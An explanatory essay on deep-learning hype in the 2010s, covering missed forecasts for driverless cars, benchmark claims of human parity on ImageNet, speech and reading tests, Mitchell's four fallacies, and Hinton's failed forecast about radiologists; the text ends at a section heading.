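# Deep learning hype in the 2010s and the missed forecasts for self-driving cars

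## Deep learning, driverless cars and the idea of a hype cycle

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting large networks of simple arithmetic units to examples. After 2012 it brought rapid gains in image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and many researchers, companies and journalists concluded that it would soon automate a wide range of human work. The best-known of these expectations was the driverless car, which was often forecast for 2020. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that several carmakers had said they would bring self-driving cars to market that year, and that none of the predictions she lists came true. Driverless taxi services grew in the 2020s, but in a narrower form than forecast.

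People still disagree about whether this record shows that the experts were wildly overoptimistic, partly because the same few words have referred to very different machines.

### Deep networks and what changed around 2012

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In a network for photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer gives a score to each possible label, such as "cyclist" or "lorry".

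Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program feeds the network a labelled picture, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error (a calculation called backpropagation) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of such steps, the network can label pictures that were not in the training set. "Deep" means only that the network has many layers. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to write a rule for what a cyclist looks like, but the lack of such rules also makes it hard for engineers to predict what a network will do with a picture unlike its training examples.

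Mitchell writes that deep networks had existed since the 1970s, and attributes their late success to huge datasets scraped from the Web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The chips were mostly graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Training consists mostly of multiplications, and these chips can do great numbers of them at once. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto combined all three advances and won the ImageNet photograph-labelling contest by a wide margin. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed test set and score that researchers use to compare AI systems on one task.

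The result mattered to anyone building a driverless car, because such a car has to recognize pedestrians, lanes and signals in camera images. But its software must also predict what other road users will do and choose a path among them.

### What "self-driving" can mean

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first published in 2014 by SAE International, an engineering society. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the system does and what is left to a person. At level 0 the person does all the driving. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1.

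At level 2 the system handles steering and speed together, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over without warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance in a motorway queue. At level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a person must take over when prompted. Level 4 is also limited to set conditions, but nobody has to take over. If something fails, the system brings the car to a safe state, such as by pulling over. SAE's examples include a driverless vehicle that follows a set route around a university campus. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. The passenger enters a destination, and the car can make the trip from any starting point, in any traffic or weather that an ordinarily skilled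 driver could manage.

The limits are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system. In one SAE example, the domain is a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A level given without its domain gives little idea of how hard the system was to engineer. SAE International points out that airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, while a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has to meet a much higher technical standard.

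The manufacturer assigns a feature's automation level according to what the feature is meant to do, because no set of tests could determine it. A prototype intended for level 4 therefore counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel and intervenes. Such an intervention is called a disengagement. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features rather than whole cars, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable for part of a trip.

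A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no driver in it. In SAE's terms it is a level 4 vehicle, and its domain is typically part of a city. A person elsewhere may still advise the car without steering it, which is called remote assistance. For example, if a robotaxi stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, a remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. If that person worked the steering and brakes instead, it would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as driving automation. The empty bag is an example of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together happen often enough to determine whether a system is safe.

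"Self-driving" can refer to almost any of this. SAE discourages the term because people use it for a vehicle with no driver present, for one in which no person is doing the driving, and for one in which a system does any part of the driving. Cars with traffic jam assist already met the loosest meaning in the 2010s, but the industry was nowhere near the strictest, level 5. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, as saying "We are not even close." The ambiguity makes it hard to score a dated forecast, meaning a prediction that names an outcome and a year, because a phrase like "self-driving cars by 2020" doesn't specify how much of the driving the cars would do.

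### The hype cycle and its critics

Many accounts of technological disappointment borrow a curve from Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on technology. The roboticist Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, applies it to the whole history of AI. Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995, and Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe its stages in detail:

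- **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, though usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
- **Peak of inflated expectations.** The mass media take up the subject and startups raise venture capital. The first products are expensive and hard to use.
- **Trough of disillusionment.** Some early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors go on improving their products.
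- **Slope of enlightenment.** Second- and third-generation products appear, and customers work out what the technology is good for. At the start of this stage often far fewer than 5 percent of the potential market has adopted it.
- **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30 percent of the intended users.

An ordinary technology takes five to eight years to pass through all this, by their estimate, and a slow one can take two decades.

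The horizontal axis of the 2003 chart is maturity and the vertical axis is "visibility", with no unit on either. Each technology has its own vertical scale, and Gartner's analysts place it on the curve by consensus. On the early part of the curve, they rely more on the amount of hype than on the state of the technology. In the explanation accompanying Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the vertical axis measures expectations instead. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, consider this inconsistency a basic weakness of the model. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions, as when a fatal crash brings driverless cars more press coverage but lowers what people expect of them.

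The 2003 account also allows so many exceptions that it is hard to think of a technology whose history would count against it. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghost" technologies work but find too few buyers, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau.

Researchers who compared the curve with data have mostly been unimpressed. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009, and checked three of them (tidal power, a coal gasification process and solar cells) against counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticised the method and called for a mathematical model to make it quantitative. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in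 Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed 20 years of the charts, and his firm said the predictions had held up "not that well". According to a summary of his article in *Worth Reading* (2020), many technologies on the charts died, and important ones became mainstream without anyone noticing.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which did follow the general shape of the hype cycle. The Economist, by contrast, reported in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. Because the curve's axis has no agreed unit, each count may be right under its own reading of the curve.

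The recovery is the part of the hype cycle that matters for driverless cars. Disappointment often follows overexcitement, but no one could have learned from the curve in 2019 whether or when driverless taxis would recover.

### Earlier promises and AI winters

AI had gone through similar hype in 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's deep networks. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes it as a room-size machine with a grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt was partly responsible for the hype, since he introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

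In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A few years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Mitchell calls what followed the first AI winter, a period in which funding and interest fall sharply after disappointed expectations. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little perceptrons could do, and in 1973 harsh official reviews in Britain and the United States led to budget cuts.

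Money returned in the early 1980s, much of it for expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists had written down. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a conference panel from 1984, near the height of that boom. Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which, five years later, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military research programme, collapsed "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", every startup failed and nobody could get money for AI. The vehicles were one item in a longer list, and McDermott immediately added that he thought the scenario unlikely, though Mitchell quotes the passage as a warning about self-driving cars in particular. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague complaining ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do what he promised in ten years,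 and he admitted on the panel that he had not. A second AI winter, which the historian Thomas Haigh (cited by Brooks) considers the real one, set in around the end of the decade.

General Motors' early ideas for automated driving depended on rebuilding the roads. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, the company showed visitors a model of America in 1960, with cars running on automated highways. In 1956 it exhibited the Firebird II, a concept car meant to follow an electric guide in the road.

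From the 1980s, researchers tried to put the equipment in the car instead. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich had a van driving itself on an empty autobahn, and in 1995 their Mercedes travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control. That same year, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with a computer steering for about 98 percent of the way while researchers worked the pedals.

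DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised three races that led directly to the driverless car projects of the 2010s. No vehicle finished the first, held in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and the best covered little more than seven miles of the course, which was about 140 miles long. Five vehicles completed a desert course the following year, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own car project in 2009.

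### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012, the year of the ImageNet result, Nevada issued Google a licence to test its cars on public roads. Over the next several years carmakers and technology companies announced driverless vehicles, many of them for around 2020. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The promised cars did not arrive in 2020, although that October Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened its driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022, and at the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise. By 2026 level 4 robotaxis were carrying paying passengers within set areas of several American and Chinese cities.

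## How benchmark results became expectations of general ability

After 2012, scores on the ImageNet benchmark improved every year, and by 2015 researchers were calling one of them better than human. The score measured performance on a narrow task under fixed rules, but many people took it as a measure of how well machines could see, and then expected machines to take over work that depends on seeing. Mitchell quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who said in 2015 that within five to ten years his company wanted to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", among which he included language and general cognition.

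### What the ImageNet contest measured

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the contest they organised. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, including strawberries, space bars and about 120 breeds of dog. The programs then had to label 100,000 new photographs, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

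A photograph often shows several objects, but the organisers could afford to label only one. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, nothing in the image indicates which one a program should name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph and accepted the answer if any guess matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

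In 2012 the University of Toronto's deep network had a top-5 error of 16.4 percent. Toronto also entered a version trained on extra images, which reached 15.3 percent, so people quote both figures. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using older methods, had 26.2 percent, no better than the previous year's winner. A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks. The winning errors below come from the organisers' account and, for the later years, from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

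| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

### The person behind the human figure

In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94 percent in image classification, compared with 5.1 percent for humans. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), was subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification."

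The human error rate of 5.1 percent came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. A sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly 1.1 percentage points, so the gap of 0.16 points was too small to tell whether the person or Microsoft's program was better. Microsoft combined six networks to get its result. Its best single network had an error of 5.71 percent when allowed five guesses per photograph, and its first guess was wrong on more than a fifth of them.

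A second annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 percent, which machines had already beaten in 2013. The two annotators were both wrong on only about 2.4 percent of the 204 photographs that they both labelled, an error rate that the contest winners did not reach until 2017. These samples are small, but they show how much the date of "human-level" vision depended on which people the machines were compared with.

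The people and the programs also failed on different pictures. About 37 percent of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar breeds or species, and another 24 percent came from not thinking of the right category. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors. Drivers need to notice such objects but have little need to tell dog breeds apart.

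He and colleagues wrote in the body of their paper that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. Later accounts repeated the number more often than the caveat. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, for example, gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5 percent without mentioning that this was one individual, and credits the later ResNet with being the first to beat it.

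ImageNet's labels also contained errors. The organisers estimated that 99.7 percent of the labels were correct, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images, on which most papers report their scores, and found about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images needed more than one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40 percent of images, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one.

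With an answer key like this, a program can gain points by learning the labelers' habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports evidence that this happened. When then-recent networks were scored against better labels, their gains were substantially smaller than on the original labels. Harder successor tests also contain labeling errors. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about 36 percent of the images in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

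### Speech in 2016 and reading in 2018

Speech researchers calculate a program's error rate by counting the words it replaced, left out or inserted compared with a reference transcript, then dividing by the number of words in the reference. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft compared their system with professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls. The Switchboard calls are between strangers discussing an assigned topic, and the CallHome calls are between friends and relatives talking freely. In the version revised in February 2017, the system had an error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard and 11.0 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.9 and 11.3 percent for the transcribers.

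To get the human figures, Microsoft added the recordings to a weekly batch of work for a transcription company, without telling anyone they were special. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The comparison was therefore with routine commercial work, which is a sensible standard for a business deciding whether to replace a transcription service but does not establish how well people can transcribe at their best.

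IBM paid for a more careful measurement of human accuracy. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers listen to each recording three or four times and a fourth check their work. The best human error rate was 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's new system had error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 percent, so the researchers concluded that parity was close on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which made those voices easier for a program to recognize. The reference transcripts were also made by people, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes, and there is no other answer key for conversation.

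The reading claim concerned SQuAD, a Stanford University test in which a program receives a passage and a question and highlights the words in the passage that answer it (Marcus, *Deep Learning*, 2018). In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44 and 82.65 percent on "exact match", the share of answers identical to one that a crowd worker had given. The human score was 82.30 percent. Stanford had calculated the human score by marking one crowd worker's answers against those of other workers, so a person who highlighted one word too many lost the point. On the test's other measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, people still scored higher than the systems, about 91 to 89. Mitchell cites a CNN headline from that year, "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

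### Where the inference broke

A benchmark score is evidence of general ability only if the program would also do well on material outside the test. Marcus argued that deep networks generalise well to new cases that fall between their training examples, but badly to cases outside the range of those examples.

Part of the trouble is shortcut learning, in which a network learns a statistical association that gives the right answers on a test for the wrong reasons. Robin Jia and Percy Liang demonstrated this on SQuAD in 2017 by adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage. One passage named John Elway as the winning quarterback of a Super Bowl. After they added a sentence about an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean, in an invented "Champ Bowl", a system that had answered correctly gave a wrong answer. Marcus reports that mean accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. The two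 systems that passed the human score in 2018 were newer, but that score came from the same test without distracting sentences.

Marcus gives a similar example from video games. DeepMind had trained a network to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A popular video claimed that the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best technique. But when researchers at another company, Vicarious, moved the paddle to a slightly different height, a newer DeepMind system failed, whereas a person who understood the idea of a paddle would have adjusted.

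Networks can also fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. An attacker can use the training calculation to adjust the pixels instead of the weights, shifting each one very slightly in the direction that increases the error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google altered a photograph of a panda this way, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Such pictures hardly ever occur by accident, so they are little help in estimating ordinary error rates, but they show that the network was relying on something other than what people see.

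Unlike these researchers, who changed the task on purpose, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep it the same in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set of 10,000 images following the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and period and giving crowd workers the same instructions. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's first-guess accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent and its top-5 accuracy from 96 to 90 percent, equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

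One might suspect that researchers had tuned their networks to the particular images in the old test. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after years of tuning. In fact they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that keeping only the easiest ones restored the old scores almost exactly.

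In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the new test set's extra difficulty to a statistical bias. To match the two sets, Recht's team had asked about ten crowd workers per image whether they agreed with its label, and some images in the new pool scored well by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads, which makes the chosen coins look rigged. With 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2 percent for the old set and 80.7 percent for the new. After the researchers corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

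This makes the networks look more reliable, but people did not find the new images harder. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* tested five trained people over a year. They were as accurate on the new set as on the old, while every network did worse on the new one. Only the latest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five overall. On the 590 categories of objects, people were still ahead by 4 percentage points on the old set and 10 on the new. By this more careful comparison, networks reached only partial parity with people, about five years after Microsoft had announced it.

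The optimists were right that the networks were improving, and the benchmark was a good way to compare them, but it poorly predicted how often a network would be wrong outside the benchmark. Driving also needs far lower error rates than a test of this size could confirm.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell thinks that even experts misread such results, because of four common assumptions about intelligence.

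Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" describes the fallacy that narrow ability lies on a continuum with general ability, so that any impressive program counts as a step towards human-level AI. Its examples include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, which admirers called a "step toward general intelligence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

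People also assume that a task is about as hard for a machine as it is for them. DeepMind's researchers called Go, the board game at which their program AlphaGo had beaten the best players, one of "the most challenging of domains". Marcus replied that charades is much harder for AI. Mitchell sees the same mistake in Andrew Ng's rule that AI could soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people don't notice how difficult perception and movement are because evolution has had a billion years to refine them.

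In 1976, Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" to criticize programmers who called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell's modern examples include David Silver of DeepMind, who said after a match that AlphaGo "thought it would win". She also argues that calling a test "reading comprehension" can lead people to conclude that a program with a high score comprehends what it reads. The CNN headline would probably not have appeared if the test had been called "highlight the matching words".

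The last assumption Mitchell criticizes is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a large enough computer with the right software would need no body. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain. The largest networks then had billions, and he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell responds with research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that human thought depends on perception, movement and emotion.

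Her evidence is a set of quotations, which show that prominent people talked in these ways. She did not measure how common the assumptions were or whether the people who held them made worse forecasts.

### Her examples in late 2026

Several abilities that Mitchell said machines lacked in 2021 are now common. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and conversational companions among the products that had proved harder to build than expected. As of late 2026, chatbots talk fluently about almost any subject, and many people use them for company. She also called transferring learning to new situations an open problem. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about photographs without separate training for each task, though it can still fail on unfamiliar problems.

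Machines have also become much better at interpreting camera images. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study of difficult ImageNet pictures on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators admitted a mistake or adopted the model's suggestion in about half the cases and were right in the rest, so the researchers now use people and models together.

Mitchell's physical examples have held up better. No robot can yet do the housework in an ordinary home without help. Walking down a crowded sidewalk is a partial exception, since robotaxis now drive among pedestrians in set areas and small delivery robots use the sidewalks of some cities. Charades is hard to judge because it combines guessing, at which current models have improved greatly, with acting, which needs a body. Common sense is even harder to judge. Models now answer most written questions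 about everyday situations correctly, which they were far from doing in 2021, but they occasionally make mistakes that no adult would.

Of the warnings about the four fallacies, the one about easy and hard tasks has the most support from these later events. In 2026, AI systems were proving open mathematical conjectures but still could not do housework. The warning about wishful mnemonics also still applies, because better programs do not make a misleading test name more accurate.

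Mitchell's argument about the first-step fallacy has held up less well. AlphaGo did not become a general system, but GPT-3's direct successors became the most general AI programs anyone has built, so the admirers she criticised were partly right. An impressive narrow result is weak evidence about general ability, but it can still be a step towards it.

Language models also challenge Mitchell's argument about the body, because they learned to converse and gained much everyday knowledge from text and images without having a body. Some networks now have more than a trillion connections and handle documents far better than the networks of the 2010s did, roughly as Hinton expected. Driving and housework, which require a machine to act in the physical world, took longer.

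## What researchers told the public, and why they said it

Hinton was roughly right about language models but wrong about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. In 2016 he made his best-known forecast, saying that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would soon do the work better. Ten years later, American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. Hinton believed what he said and knew the technology as well as anyone, so neither dishonesty nor technical ignorance explains the mistake.

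### Hinton's advice in 2016

In October 2016, Hinton spoke at a one-day Toronto conference on the business of machine learning. According to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), about 600 people attended, including technology executives, investors, journalists and government ministers. *Is the singularity near* has the fullest transcript of his remark about radiologists. He compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. He added that it might take ten, but that there were plenty of radiologists already.

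Hinton made the forecast more than once. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes a tweet from the same month with the same advice and the same five years. In 2017 Hinton repeated the forecast to the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee of *The New Yorker*, again with ten years as the outer limit. He told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that he had also said it at a hospital, where "It did not go down too well."

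Later retellings of Hinton's forecast tend to leave out the ten years and overstate the claim. For example, Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) says Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. He actually forecast that software would "do better" than radiologists, and only his advice implied the end of the profession.

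The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would take over diagnosis from images, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists. That advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and radiologists' daily work, which were outside Hinton's expertise. Gans recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who were on stage with Hinton, didn't object, and that he found the argument compelling himself.

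The advice made sense if the forecast was right. An American doctor needs five or six years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so anyone who started in 2016 would have finished just as the software was forecast to outperform them.

### From reading scans to doing the job

Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, they spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with the treating doctors and sometimes with patients, teaching, and checking whether colleagues had ordered the right scan. The figure is old and comes from hospital staff, and one reader of her article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images.

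Suppose, though, that reading scans does take 36 percent of a radiologist's time and that software takes over all of it. Each scan then needs 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time, so the same staff can handle 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. If demand grows by 56 percent, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

Growth on that scale has happened. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General Hospital the number of CT scans each radiologist could read rose by 98 percent within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Faster results made scans more useful, so doctors ordered more of them, and the number of imaging examinations per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Economists call such demand elastic because it responds strongly to a fall in price or waiting time.

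Reading the images also turned out to be harder than the early results suggested. CheXNet, a network from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but this was a narrow task. Mousa explains that most such programs look for one finding in one kind of image, so a hospital would need dozens to cover a modest part of a radiologist's day. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. One radiologist told her about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

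Some of this was already known in 2016. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 it was used on about 74 percent of them. In early trials it helped radiologists find more cancers. But when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 ordinary clinics, the clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Doctors may have trusted it too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's marks caught barely half of the malignancies, while others who read the same films without them caught 68 percent. The software was much cruder than a deep network, so Hinton had some reason to expect better results from one. Still, the software's record was the best available evidence of what happens when a program that does well in trials reaches a clinic.

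Law and insurance also create obstacles that better software alone can't remove. The US Food and Drug Administration sets a much higher standard for a program that reads images on its own than for one that assists a doctor. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because they fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation.

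### Radiologists and their software since then

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Lohr (2025) found in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system based in Minnesota, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

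An ageing population accounts for part of the demand, so these numbers do not prove that AI creates work for radiologists. But the advice was bad, because if American programmes had closed in 2016, the country would now be missing about five graduating classes during a shortage. Few people took the advice that far, though a young physician writing in The New Republic calls Hinton's words "consequential" and remembers many articles in the late 2010s about the end of the specialty.

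AI has meanwhile spread further in radiology than in any other branch of medicine. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. At the Mayo Clinic, Lohr watched a kidney specialist click an icon and get a measurement that used to take her 15 to 30 minutes by hand. She was happy to give up measuring but did not want to give up interpretation.

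But clearance is a poor measure of use. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of those who had begun trying or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (May 2026) still found that the tools needed too much checking to relieve the shortage.

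Mousa's point about programs that find only one thing may soon be out of date, because the software is becoming broader. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that draft preliminary interpretations. In September 2026, Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* reported that *Science* had published a general-purpose medical imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba.

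Wu argues that radiologists should be trained even if the software doesn't stay narrow, because nobody can safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which a program finds 95 percent of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90 percent. The radiologists catch some of the nodules that the program misses, so the two together do better than either alone. This holds only if the radiologists overrule the program in the right cases, and the mammogram trial suggests they may not.

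### How Hinton corrected himself

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected that within a few years a radiologist and an AI system would together interpret most medical images.

He went further in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. The first was that demand is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The second was that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

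Parts of his account are inaccurate. He said he had thought of the remark as part of a hospital lecture, not as a public statement. He did give a hospital talk, but he also made the forecast at a conference full of journalists and investors, on Twitter and to *The New Yorker*. He also said that around a hundred AI systems had been approved for interpreting scans, when regulators had cleared about a thousand devices for radiology.

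Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading of scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases, but he says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. This time he also considered demand. In the same interview, he predicted that AI will replace everyone who works in call centres, because the number of complaints about bills does not grow when answering them gets cheaper. The interviewer replied that companies using AI on the phones were finding that their human staff had longer and more useful conversations, which again concerns what the job involves.

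Some parts of the original forecast failed worse than others, and its advice failed completely. Within five years, software had matched or beaten radiologists at some individual findings, at least in tests. But by 2021 it was still not better at reading scans in general, and in 2026 doctors still make the final reading.

Better forecasts were available at the time, even at the same conference. Its organiser, the economist Ajay Agrawal, predicted that AI would make prediction cheap and so increase demand for jobs that need judgment. He, Gans and a colleague then studied what radiologists do, and concluded in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and deciding when to override the software. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles.

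### Andrew Ng's one-second rule

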